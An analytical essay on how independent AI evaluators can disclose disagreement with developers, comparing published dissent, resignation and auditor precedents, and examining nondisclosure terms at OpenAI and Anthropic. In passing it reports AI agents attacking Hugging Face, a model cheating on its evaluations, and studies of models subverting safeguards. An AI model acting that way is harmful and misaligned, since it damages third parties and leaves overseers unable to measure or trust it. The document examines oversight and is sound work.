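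METR still drew a conclusion about risk, even though its own measurement had failed. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. On 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made the stronger claim that the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR's published conclusion covered only the Critical threshold, but a reader who saw that METR had evaluated the model could easily assume that it had confirmed both claims.

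### What developers could change before publication

METR disclosed the terms on which it published several of these reports, and those terms gave the developers more power than they appear to have used.

| METR publication | The developer's power | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between two models |
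| Review of the automated research argument, May 2026 | The same | No redactions |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | Nothing in the conclusions, takeaways or tone |

Anthropic's veto over publication was less dangerous than it looks, because METR was free to tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had blocked publication, METR could have drawn attention to the missing review, much as a noisy withdrawal would. METR said it wanted future terms to let Anthropic redact its review but not block it.

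With OpenAI, METR relied on an informal understanding that the company would check for confidential material but not judge METR's conclusions. METR reported that OpenAI had kept to this, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" because OpenAI's legal rights went further than the understanding. The warning is useful, but in giving it METR also conceded that the public would have had no protection if the two had seriously disagreed.

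Evaluators can also describe what a developer has removed. After an earlier METR report on an OpenAI model, Lucas Sato of METR answered readers' questions by listing the kinds of material METR had left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers cannot check this, but they know what kinds of evidence are missing.

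### The Hugging Face investigation

The hardest test of this practice so far came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to analyse the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited their work to the events of 7 to 13 July. The researchers published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account.

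OpenAI had planned to have the researchers on site for two days. They pointed out gaps in the data, and the work grew to six days over three visits. Reuters reported that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. If the researchers had walked out when they found the gaps, they could have truthfully announced that OpenAI's records were incomplete, but they would not have seen the fuller set. This is probably the best evidence for staying in the missing-logs case, because the researchers' complaint led OpenAI to provide records it had not at first supplied.

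It also shows how a developer can weaken an investigation without refusing anything. The researchers received the fullest evidence, and a great deal of it, at the end of their time on site. Mother Jones reported that the team had to "heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which the researchers described as much less reliable than people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The researchers disclosed the problem, so readers can allow for it, but nobody knows what a team with more time would have found.

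OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. This was more editing than METR had reported in June, when OpenAI's review did not change the tone.

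The authors also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. No developer had to threaten anything for this to happen. The authors' reasoning is easy to defend, since a harsh report might do more harm than good if it left the next incident uninvestigated.

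Softening a report's wording weakens the case for published dissent, which depends on readers being able to take a verifier's words at face value. Readers use emphasis and tone to judge whether a problem is serious. They can see where a disclosed redaction was made, but they cannot tell which sentences were softened, even if they know that some were. The authors deserve credit for disclosing the softening, but the disclosure doesn't let anyone undo its effect.

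OpenAI kept working with METR, although the embedded assessment it agreed to in November had a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

### Disagreement without departure

None of the evaluators in these cases publicly ended its work with a developer over the disagreement. Publishing their dissent may have made leaving unnecessary, which would fit METR's later work with Anthropic and OpenAI, or they may have felt unable to leave. These few cases, most of them involving METR, are not enough to show which explanation is right or to rule out that an evaluator elsewhere has left in protest.

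An evaluator can also stop working with a developer without announcing it. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists its contributions to developers' system cards. After Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the entries up to July cover three OpenAI models and one from Meta, but none from Anthropic. The reason may be ordinary, such as a staff shortage or an agreement to wait until Apollo had better tests. The list does not include a reason, and no rule like the one for departing auditors required either organisation to explain. An AI evaluator usually works on one model at a time, so either side can end the relationship by not arranging another evaluation.

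The cases show that some developers will keep working with an evaluator that has published criticism of them. They provide no evidence about disagreements that evaluators never made public or criticism that developers blocked from publication.

### A dissent on page 119

Critics of published dissent also argue that nobody reads it. Apollo's statement appeared on page 119 of a system card with more than 200 pages, under the heading "External testing from Apollo Research", which did not indicate that Apollo had declined to assess the model. In the abstract, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 "a well-aligned model" and did not mention Apollo. A critic on LessWrong wrote in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* that the outcome was "buried as a procedural footnote" when it should have been "a flashing alarm". A paragraph in the middle of a technical document is unlikely to alarm people as much as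 Ernst & Young's resignation did.

The objection also applies in part to dissents that are easy to find. METR criticized Anthropic's argument in the summary of its May review but ended the summary by agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion, and a busy reader would probably remember the agreement.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation best shows how specialists can find a dissent and pass it on to people who would never open the original. METR published the evaluation on its own website, and in the summary it gave the three estimates and declined to endorse any of them. The newsletter Transformer covered the problem in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the trade press followed a month later with eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Specialists are more likely to pass on a story about a model that cheats on its tests than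 one about a badly worded staff survey, so press interest is a poor measure of a dissent's importance.

Most of the problem comes from where the dissent appears and how the verifier words it, and both can be fixed. Apollo's statement appeared in Anthropic's document, and Anthropic decided where to put it. A verifier that publishes separately can open with its conclusion and then give its reasons, as auditors do in a qualified opinion. In the missing-logs case, the first line of the report could be "We could not confirm the developer's claim, because it withheld the usage logs for 8% of the quarter." The contract could also require the developer to print that line wherever it repeats the claim, so that readers could learn of the disagreement without finding the verifier's report.

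## What outsiders can learn when a verifier leaves

A resignation is easier to notice than a paragraph on page 119 of a system card, but outsiders still have to work out what it means, because verifiers also leave clients for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of staff. How much outsiders can learn from a departure depends on how often verifiers leave developers that are hiding a serious problem, compared with how often they leave other developers.

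### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 developers each have a verifier and that 100 of the developers are hiding a serious problem. In a given year, verifiers leave 30% of those 100 developers and 5% of the other 900.

Verifiers then leave 30 of the 100 developers that have a hidden problem and 45 of the 900 that don't. For an outsider who knows only that a developer's verifier has left, the probability of a serious problem rises from 10% to 40%, because 30 of these 75 developers are hiding one. That is a large increase, but the developer still probably has no serious problem.

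Now suppose that departing verifiers truthfully state why they left, and that their reasons clear four fifths (36) of the 45 innocent developers. The other nine might include developers that refused to hand over records only to protect an unannounced product. If the stated reason doesn't clear the developer, the probability of a hidden problem is 30 in 39, or 77%.

| What outsiders know | Developers in this position | Those hiding a serious problem | Probability |
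|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier left, and nobody said why | 75 | 30 | 40% |
| The verifier left, and its truthful reason does not clear the developer | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| The verifier stayed | 925 | 70 | 7.6% |
| Nothing, because departures are secret | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A verifier's decision to stay is only slightly reassuring, because most verifiers of developers with hidden problems also stay. Outsiders would learn more if verifiers gave truthful reasons for leaving than if they left more often. Even if verifiers left every developer with a hidden problem, an unexplained departure would raise the probability of such a problem to only 69% (100 of 145 departures).

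A public resignation with reasons would therefore raise everyone's estimate to 77%. A notice sent only to a regulator would leave the public's estimate at 10%. The regulator's estimate would rise to 40% if the notice could have been sent for any reason, and closer to 77% if verifiers sent one only for serious reasons, as the SEC intended in 2002. If a verifier objects in private and then leaves quietly, outsiders learn nothing. They also can't be reassured by a verifier that stays, because they wouldn't know if it had left.

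A verifier that stays and publishes a dissent also gives its reasons, so outsiders learn much of what they would have learned from a resignation. Resigning is further evidence that the verifier thought the matter was worth losing a client over.

In the missing-logs case, the verifier would leave because the developer refused to hand over a week of records, and outsiders would have to decide how suspicious that refusal is. A member of Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck described the difficulty. If assessors rate a secretive developer by their best guess, a developer with surprisingly bad records does better by hiding them. If they assume the worst, the developer can tell its staff and others with inside knowledge that the assessors have no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies on safety, ran into the second problem. It rated Google poorly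 on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. Based on the arithmetic, a middle course would be to ask how often a developer with nothing to hide would refuse the same request.

### Share prices after an auditor leaves

Many auditors have left the companies they audited, and researchers have studied how investors react. The researchers usually measure the *abnormal return*, the difference between a share price's actual movement and the movement expected without the announcement.

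Investors react more to an auditor's resignation than to its dismissal. According to *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018), Lynch (2008) compared companies that named a new auditor when they announced the old one's departure with companies that named one days or weeks later. Share prices did not change significantly in the first group but fell by an average of 2.28% in the second. Within the second group, the fall was 2.86% when the auditor had resigned, 2.04% when it had declined to stand for re-election, and 1.06% when the company had dismissed it. Companies with no replacement ready were probably not expecting the change, and investors seem to have concluded this.

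Investors also react to the reasons disclosed when an auditor leaves. *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* (Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan, 2003) examined 1,264 auditor changes between 1993 and 1996. In 118 of them, or about 9%, the company disclosed a reportable event, such as the auditor's unwillingness to rely on what management told it. Their shares had an abnormal return of −2.75% over the three days around the disclosure and −5.53% over seven days. The result held after controlling for resignations and disagreements announced at the same time. Investors responded more strongly to doubts about the reliability of management or the accounts than to weak internal controls. If readers of AI attestations behave similarly, "we cannot rely on what the developer tells us" will alarm them more than "the monitoring system has gaps".

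*Auditor resignations* (Shu, 2000) found that the size of the fall in share price after a resignation varied with the risk of lawsuits, and Griffin and Lont (2010) found larger falls at companies with past securities lawsuits or a higher risk of bankruptcy. These findings roughly match the arithmetic in the worked example, where a departure raises the probability that a developer is unsound from 10% to 40%. If outsiders had considered the developer almost certainly sound, the same departure would raise that probability only from 1% to about 6%. Outsiders would therefore learn less from a departure at a trusted developer, even if the verifier had equally good grounds for leaving.

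These averages are small beside Super Micro's loss of a third of its value in a day, after an unusually blunt letter from its auditor. They may also leave out part of the reaction, because most researchers look only at a few days around an announcement. *How do investors react to auditor resignations?* (2019) describes a fall that begins 60 days before the announcement and continues for at least 30 days after it. Some investors may have heard about the trouble early, or the company may have had other bad news that also drove the auditor away. In either case, investors are reacting to more than the resignation.

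### Whether trouble follows

A falling share price shows that investors are worried, but they could be wrong. A better test is whether companies later have to restate (correct) their published accounts.

PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) counts major restatements from 2005 to 2024. About 3% of companies announced one each year, and 29% of those had changed auditor in the year before. Among companies in general, only 11% changed auditor in an average year. From these figures, an outsider can roughly estimate that a company that has changed auditor has an 8% chance of announcing a major restatement within a year, compared with 2.4% for other companies. Companies that change auditor are therefore more than three times as likely to announce one, but more than nine in ten do not.

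Part of this difference may arise because a new auditor can find mistakes that the old one missed, whatever the old one's reasons for leaving. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors, welcomed this "fresh-eyes" effect in a report described in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Tell the Public Why the Auditor Split* (2007). It had found restatements and disclosures of weak controls almost three times as often within a year of an auditor change as among all companies. Restatements can also lead to resignations. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* estimates that a restatement greatly raises the odds that the auditor will resign, so some auditors leave after the problem is already public.

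Companies seem more likely to face class-action lawsuits, have problems with internal controls and lose their place on a national stock exchange in the three years after an auditor resigns, according to *Auditor resignation and risk factors* (2015). But a resigning auditor hasn't always seen something wrong. Shu found that auditors also resign because they and the client no longer suit each other, and that the likely cause was more often a change at the auditor than at the client. A close equivalent would be an AI evaluator that drops a developer because the evaluator's own research plans have changed.

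### How often anyone gives the reason

In the worked example, stated reasons raised the probability from 40% to 77%, but in practice companies rarely give useful ones. Glass Lewis found that 1,322 US listed companies changed auditor in 2006 and that investors had to guess why in about three quarters of the cases, according to Compliance Week. Under the filing rules, a company that reports no dispute does not have to explain why it and its auditor parted.

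Even the disputes that companies disclose have been poor predictors of later restatements. The accounting researchers Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens studied about 1,400 auditor firings (Roddel 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*). They found that companies that reported a disagreement or another of the auditor's concerns were no more likely to restate their accounts later than companies that reported none. Burks attributed this to companies disclosing such concerns rarely and inconsistently, even though the rules require it.

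The date of a firing was more informative. Companies almost always engage their auditor early in the financial year, so a company that fires it later has changed its mind within months. Firings in the third or fourth quarter, or during the audit work after the year ended, raised the chance of a later restatement by roughly 40%. Companies that fired an auditor late were no more likely to report a dispute. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marsh's *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*, attributes the pattern to undisclosed conflicts rather than to a new auditor's difficulties in taking over.

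Kim, Mande and Son (2023), in *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork*, used companies' Form 8-K announcements from 2003 to 2017 to compare auditor changes made after the financial year ended, but before the auditor signed its report, with changes made earlier. About 10% of changes came this late. The companies that made them were riskier and more likely to restate their accounts in the new auditor's first year, and their shares fell further. Investors therefore had the greatest need for disclosure from these companies, but the companies disclosed fewer adverse events than those that changed auditor in the fourth quarter, which in turn disclosed fewer than those that changed earlier.

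In one of their examples, Suffolk Bancorp dismissed its auditor, Grant Thornton, in January 2012, before the audit of its 2011 accounts was finished. The company disclosed a disagreement about how management estimated part of its reserve for bad loans but said this was not the reason for the dismissal, and investors had to decide whether to believe it.

A company can also fire an auditor that is about to resign, or negotiate a departure and report it as its own decision. *Auditor Resignations, Litigation Risk and Litigation Experience* (Scholz, 2003) found that resignations and dismissals in the computer industry from 1988 to 1995 looked alike, and suggested that some dismissals were really resignations. *CFO* magazine reported that the restatement risk after a late dismissal is close to the risk after a resignation.

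False labels would weaken the signal in the worked example but not remove it. Suppose half of the 30 troubled developers that lose a verifier pass the departure off as routine. Their 15 departures join the 36 that really were routine, so the chance of a hidden problem after a departure labelled routine is 29%. The chance after an openly contested departure falls from 77% to 63%. Outsiders who know that developers sometimes mislabel departures should therefore treat even a departure labelled routine as mildly bad news.

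This weakens the case for simply copying the auditors' rule, because the departing firm's right of reply apparently doesn't reliably keep companies honest. When a company leaves out a dispute, its auditor may find it easier to agree with a short, bland announcement than to argue publicly with a former client. Britain has had a similar problem, even though the auditor there writes the first statement. Dunn and colleagues (1999) found that very few resigning British auditors mentioned anything that shareholders or creditors ought to know.

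Asking a direct question may work better. In 2010 the SEC asked Blue Wave Group why it had fired its auditor. The company answered that the auditor had misled it about its expertise, lacked "the work ethic that the company felt was needed", and had made an employee who was still a student the main contact. This was only the company's side, but readers learned far more from it than from the usual filing. Burks and Stevens suggested that regulators ask such questions regularly instead of rewriting the disclosure rule again.

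### What these studies cannot show about AI developers

Researchers can measure investors' reactions only where shares trade. A privately owned developer has no public daily share price, and a lender or large investor that becomes worried has no reason to announce it.

A share price would be a poor measure of how serious a verifier's concern is, even for a listed developer. Investors look at how an announcement will affect profits, while users and governments care about harm to other people. Google's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so its shares might barely move if a verifier left over biological-weapons tests, however serious the concern was.

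AI has no good equivalent of restatements either. A company that restates its accounts confirms, some months or years later, that the figures were wrong, so researchers can tell which departing auditors had reason to worry. If a developer's monitoring missed some sessions and nothing bad happened in them, the public may never find out. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an exception because the victim noticed it.

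Researchers can compare thousands of auditor changes because listed companies have to announce each one. AI has only a few dozen evaluators, and nobody has to announce when one stops work. Nobody can estimate how often evaluators leave sound developers, so the 5% in the worked example remains an assumption. The auditing studies still support some general conclusions for AI: the reasons for a departure matter, companies avoid giving them, and the timing is hard to disguise. If an evaluator left a week before a model's release, outsiders would probably learn something from the timing even if both sides kept quiet.

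### Whether a dependent verifier would leave

None of this helps outsiders if the verifier is afraid to leave. Auditors have a selfish reason to drop a dishonest client, since they may end up in court alongside it if they stay. Shu found that auditors were more likely to resign as a client's legal exposure grew. An AI evaluator probably has much less to fear from lawsuits, and it loses access to the developer's next model if it leaves, so its interests usually favour staying.

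This reluctance would make departures rarer and less informative. Suppose that verifiers still leave 5% of sound developers because they run out of staff or money, but leave only 6% of developers with a hidden problem. Six of every 51 departures would then involve a developer with a hidden problem, so a departure would raise the probability of a hidden problem only from 10% to 12%. A verifier that left in protest would have to say why, or outsiders would assume it had run short of staff.

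In a discussion of Buck's post, a commenter compared the assessors' position to having a sibling who confides in you until you tell your parents, and cited Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, stayed quiet because the client was too valuable to lose. Buck agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning", but replied that Redwood Research mostly escapes it because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers. Losing them, he said, would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

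That answer works well for Redwood, which can do other research, but less well for an organisation that mainly tests unreleased models, because it needs developers' permission to test them. Even Redwood had some worries about deterring developers when it and METR wrote up the Hugging Face attack.

Critics have also looked at where evaluators get their money and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. He argued that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures".

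He expected people to reply that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees of AI companies have sold their shares or changed their views. Neither reply would satisfy him, because he objects to the structure, not to anyone's motives. He also quoted METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, in which the test is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less if METR published every detail of its staff's conflicts. He thinks many people would.

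The forum's standard, AEF-1, is meant to deal with such conflicts, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it misses several. Its checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer at the same time, but not whether they recently did or hope to soon. A METR assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No". He also argued that the standard cannot stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.

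An evaluator who wants a job at the developer has a reason not to urge colleagues to walk out, so this criticism is directly relevant to departures. But Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to METR's own disclosures about the assessment, so readers could learn of the talks even though the checklist did not cover them. The better remedy would be to take the evaluator in those talks off the assessment.

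The funding argument is harder to apply here, because money from charities can make leaving easier. Unlike an auditor, which loses a fee when it resigns, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so a developer it leaves can cut off METR's access but not its staff's salaries. If Bak-Coleman is right about the donors' investments, the donors may prefer that evaluators not damage the companies, but he offers no case in which a donor discouraged an evaluator from leaving.

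Some conflicts could make an evaluator too ready to leave. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman pointed out that if Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. He also noted that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control. If Goodfire left OpenAI in protest, OpenAI could publicly blame the departure on a rival's investment. Because people might then doubt even an honest protest, evaluators have reason to avoid ties to a developer's competitors as well as to the developer itself.

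Outsiders cannot tell from public evidence whether evaluators would leave if they should. An organisation that depends on access has less to lose by dissenting than by leaving, so it is more likely to dissent, as METR's record with Anthropic suggests. An evaluator could make its departures more likely and more informative by announcing in advance what would make it leave, such as a developer's refusal to supply records that a safety claim depends on. Outsiders could then hold it to those conditions.

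### Hiring a more pliable verifier

A client that loses a verifier, or expects a bad report from one, may go opinion shopping. Early researchers in the US concluded that this didn't work for audit clients, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, thought the right comparison was between the opinion the old auditor would have given if it had stayed and the opinion expected from a new firm. He estimated the old auditor's opinion from data on companies that kept their auditors as well as companies that changed. American companies tended to dismiss auditors when the old firm was more likely than a new one to give an unfavourable opinion. He estimated that opinion shopping explained 17% of dismissals between 1996 and 1998.

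Companies that shopped for opinions dismissed their auditors later in the reporting period than other companies did. They may have been waiting to see what the auditor would conclude, giving the next auditor less time to find problems, or taking longer to find a compliant firm. Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals. When a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave afterwards, because management forced them out or because they did not want to be associated with the decision. These data predate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so these patterns may have changed since.

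Troubled clients also tend to end up with smaller auditors. Shu found this among companies with growing litigation risk. *Earnings volatility and auditor risk assessments* (Bryan and Mason, 2020) found that when one of the four largest firms resigned, clients with the most volatile earnings were more likely to move to a firm outside that group. A smaller firm may depend more on each client, though that doesn't necessarily make it more pliable. New auditors seem to notice the risk. *Audit fees around dismissals and resignations* (Griffin and Lont, 2011) found that they charged unusually high fees after a resignation, but lower fees than normal after a dismissal.

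How much a successor's clean attestation can reassure outsiders depends on how strict the successor is. In the worked example, an unexplained departure left a 40% chance of a hidden problem. Suppose any new verifier would give a clean attestation to 90% of sound developers.

| How the new verifier treats developers with a hidden problem | Probability of a hidden problem after its clean attestation |
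|---|---|
| Strict: wrongly clears 10% of them | 7% |
| Lenient: wrongly clears 50% of them | 27% |
| Pliable: clears 90% of them, as it does sound developers | 40% |

A strict successor's signature makes the developer look slightly safer than it did before anyone left, but a pliable successor's signature should not change anyone's mind. Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of successor has signed. They could give some weight to BDO's opinion on Super Micro because BDO is a large firm with a reputation to lose, and because it criticised the company's controls in the same report.

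American rules make it harder for a company to shop for a more agreeable auditor. According to Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026), a listed company's audit committee, not its management, must be directly responsible for appointing the auditor. The company must also disclose in its filings if it has stopped the old auditor from talking freely to the new one, who could learn from that conversation which evidence to ask for. OPM Leasing's replacement lawyers had no such conversation with their predecessors.

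Another rule applies when a company's dispute with its old auditor still affects the accounts and the new auditor accepts a different treatment from the one its predecessor thought correct. The company must then disclose in its annual report what its accounts would have looked like under the old auditor's treatment, so investors can see how much the change of auditor affected the reported figures.

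An AI version of this rule would work well in the missing-logs case. Suppose the first verifier leaves because the developer withheld 8% of the usage logs, and the developer then asks a second verifier to confirm a claim about only the other 92%. The second verifier could truthfully give a clean attestation. Under the rule, the developer would have to publish the claim the first verifier refused to confirm, and the reason for the refusal, next to that attestation. Readers could then see that the developer had narrowed its claim.

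No such rule binds AI developers, but the field's small size may offer some protection. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member previously advised Transluce, and he counts such ties against the evaluators' independence. The same ties could make opinion shopping harder, because a second evaluator may know the people at the first well enough to ask why they left. Those people could answer only if the agreements they had signed allowed it.

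## What nondisclosure agreements in AI testing let a verifier say

A verifier usually signs a nondisclosure agreement before it sees any evidence, so it accepts limits on what it can say before it knows whether it will have any objections. Outsiders rarely see these agreements in full. The known terms come from developers' published excerpts, evaluators' summaries and press reports. These terms changed a good deal between November 2025 and December 2026.

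### OpenAI's terms in 2025

The most detailed wording is in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which reproduced parts of the company's contracts with outside organisations that test its models before release. A tester could publish its results for non-commercial research or education, but only if OpenAI had approved the publication in writing and the text revealed none of OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission.

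The contracts treated three things as confidential:

- anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the tester learned through the work
- the tester's own work product
- the terms of the agreement.

The tester's work product is confidential, so its conclusions probably are too, even if it reached them without using any secret. The terms are also confidential, so a tester that cannot publish may be unable to tell readers which clause is stopping it. OpenAI eased this second problem by publishing the excerpts itself.

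A tester can still disclose information that was already public, that it already had, or that it got from someone entitled to share it. It can report results from the publicly released version of an OpenAI model in a non-commercial research paper. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A tester can also disclose what a law or court order requires, if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The outside party is the "Supplier" in some excerpts and the "Receiving Party" in another, so the excerpts may come from different contracts, and some testers may not have all of these exceptions.

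OpenAI argued that nondisclosure agreements let it share material it would otherwise keep to itself. It pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that it had reviewed and allowed them to publish. It reviews drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. The accuracy review gives it more power over a verifier that disagrees with it, because OpenAI is then judging whether the verifier is right, which may be what the two sides dispute, and not only whether a passage reveals a secret.

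### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But the existing contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

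Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over publications. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The companies were worried that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The bar on simultaneous work addresses the worry fairly directly, but having employees watch the teams would also discourage company staff from speaking frankly to the evaluators.

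Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI did not explain who decides whether a redaction is major.

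Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A clause guaranteeing editorial independence can't fully solve this problem, because the developer still decides whom to invite next time.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its approach on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic would give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Reuters reported that Anthropic puts evaluators in one of three tiers, which determines how freely they can publish.

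| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Whether it can publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | None |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much as in the second tier | METR |

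METR's terms are clearly better than those it had in the spring, when Anthropic could veto a whole review. Anthropic can no longer block METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists what Anthropic can ask METR to remove: customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material itself. Anthropic therefore can't silence the evaluators' conclusions, as the headline of Boero's (2026) *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says of the evaluators in general, but it can still remove some of the evidence.

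Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot dismiss them.

The tiers also give the least freedom to the evaluators that depend most on Anthropic's goodwill. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Trusting a new partner gradually is reasonable, but SecureBio now has a reason to avoid a public quarrel during the review, because the review will help decide whether Anthropic expands its access and rights.

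On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the August report. According to the review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced in October. The parties may have agreed on these terms before the new arrangement. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it reviewed had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

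The terms therefore let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, but gave readers less help in checking it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes METR's report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In that report, METR acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

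### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is the best available example of a contract written with disagreement in mind. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 16 November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Apollo called it essential that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of the work. Apollo calls these *meta-transparency rights*, and they allow a verifier to describe how much it could see and say, even if the evidence stays secret.

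Apollo summarised the terms in a thread that thezvi quoted. It will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and another on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion. Each will cover Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. The promise to include those questions is modest but useful, because a verifier that reported only the questions it had answered could make a partial examination look complete.

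OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo found that a monitoring system missed 5% of sessions, OpenAI could not ask it to remove the figure merely because it was embarrassing, but might be able to object that the figure would help an attacker or reveal how the system works. The word "simply" allows such an objection. A finding can be both unfavourable and confidential, and an outsider cannot tell which prompted a redaction. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

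A similar rule covers what Apollo can see. OpenAI can withhold information on several grounds, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information might look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This limits the damage if OpenAI overuses its right to redact. For example, Apollo could tell readers that it rates a risk as moderate, that OpenAI removed the two most important experiments, and that readers should not expect to be able to check the rating. The redactions would protect OpenAI's secrets but make the report less reassuring.

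Stricter rules apply to what Apollo learns from conversations with staff. Apollo can publish this information only if it can establish it independently or if OpenAI confirms it in a "formal attestation". If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team turned off monitoring for a weekend. Apollo finds no records of that weekend and asks OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account, but OpenAI declines. Apollo cannot publish the account, but it can write that OpenAI declined to attest to something OpenAI staff had said, and that this makes Apollo less confident in its conclusion about internal use.

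A declined attestation is hard for outsiders to interpret. The engineer may have been mistaken, in which case OpenAI was right to decline. As with departures, how much readers can learn from a refusal depends on how often the reason is innocent. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined, if its right to explain its limitations extends that far.

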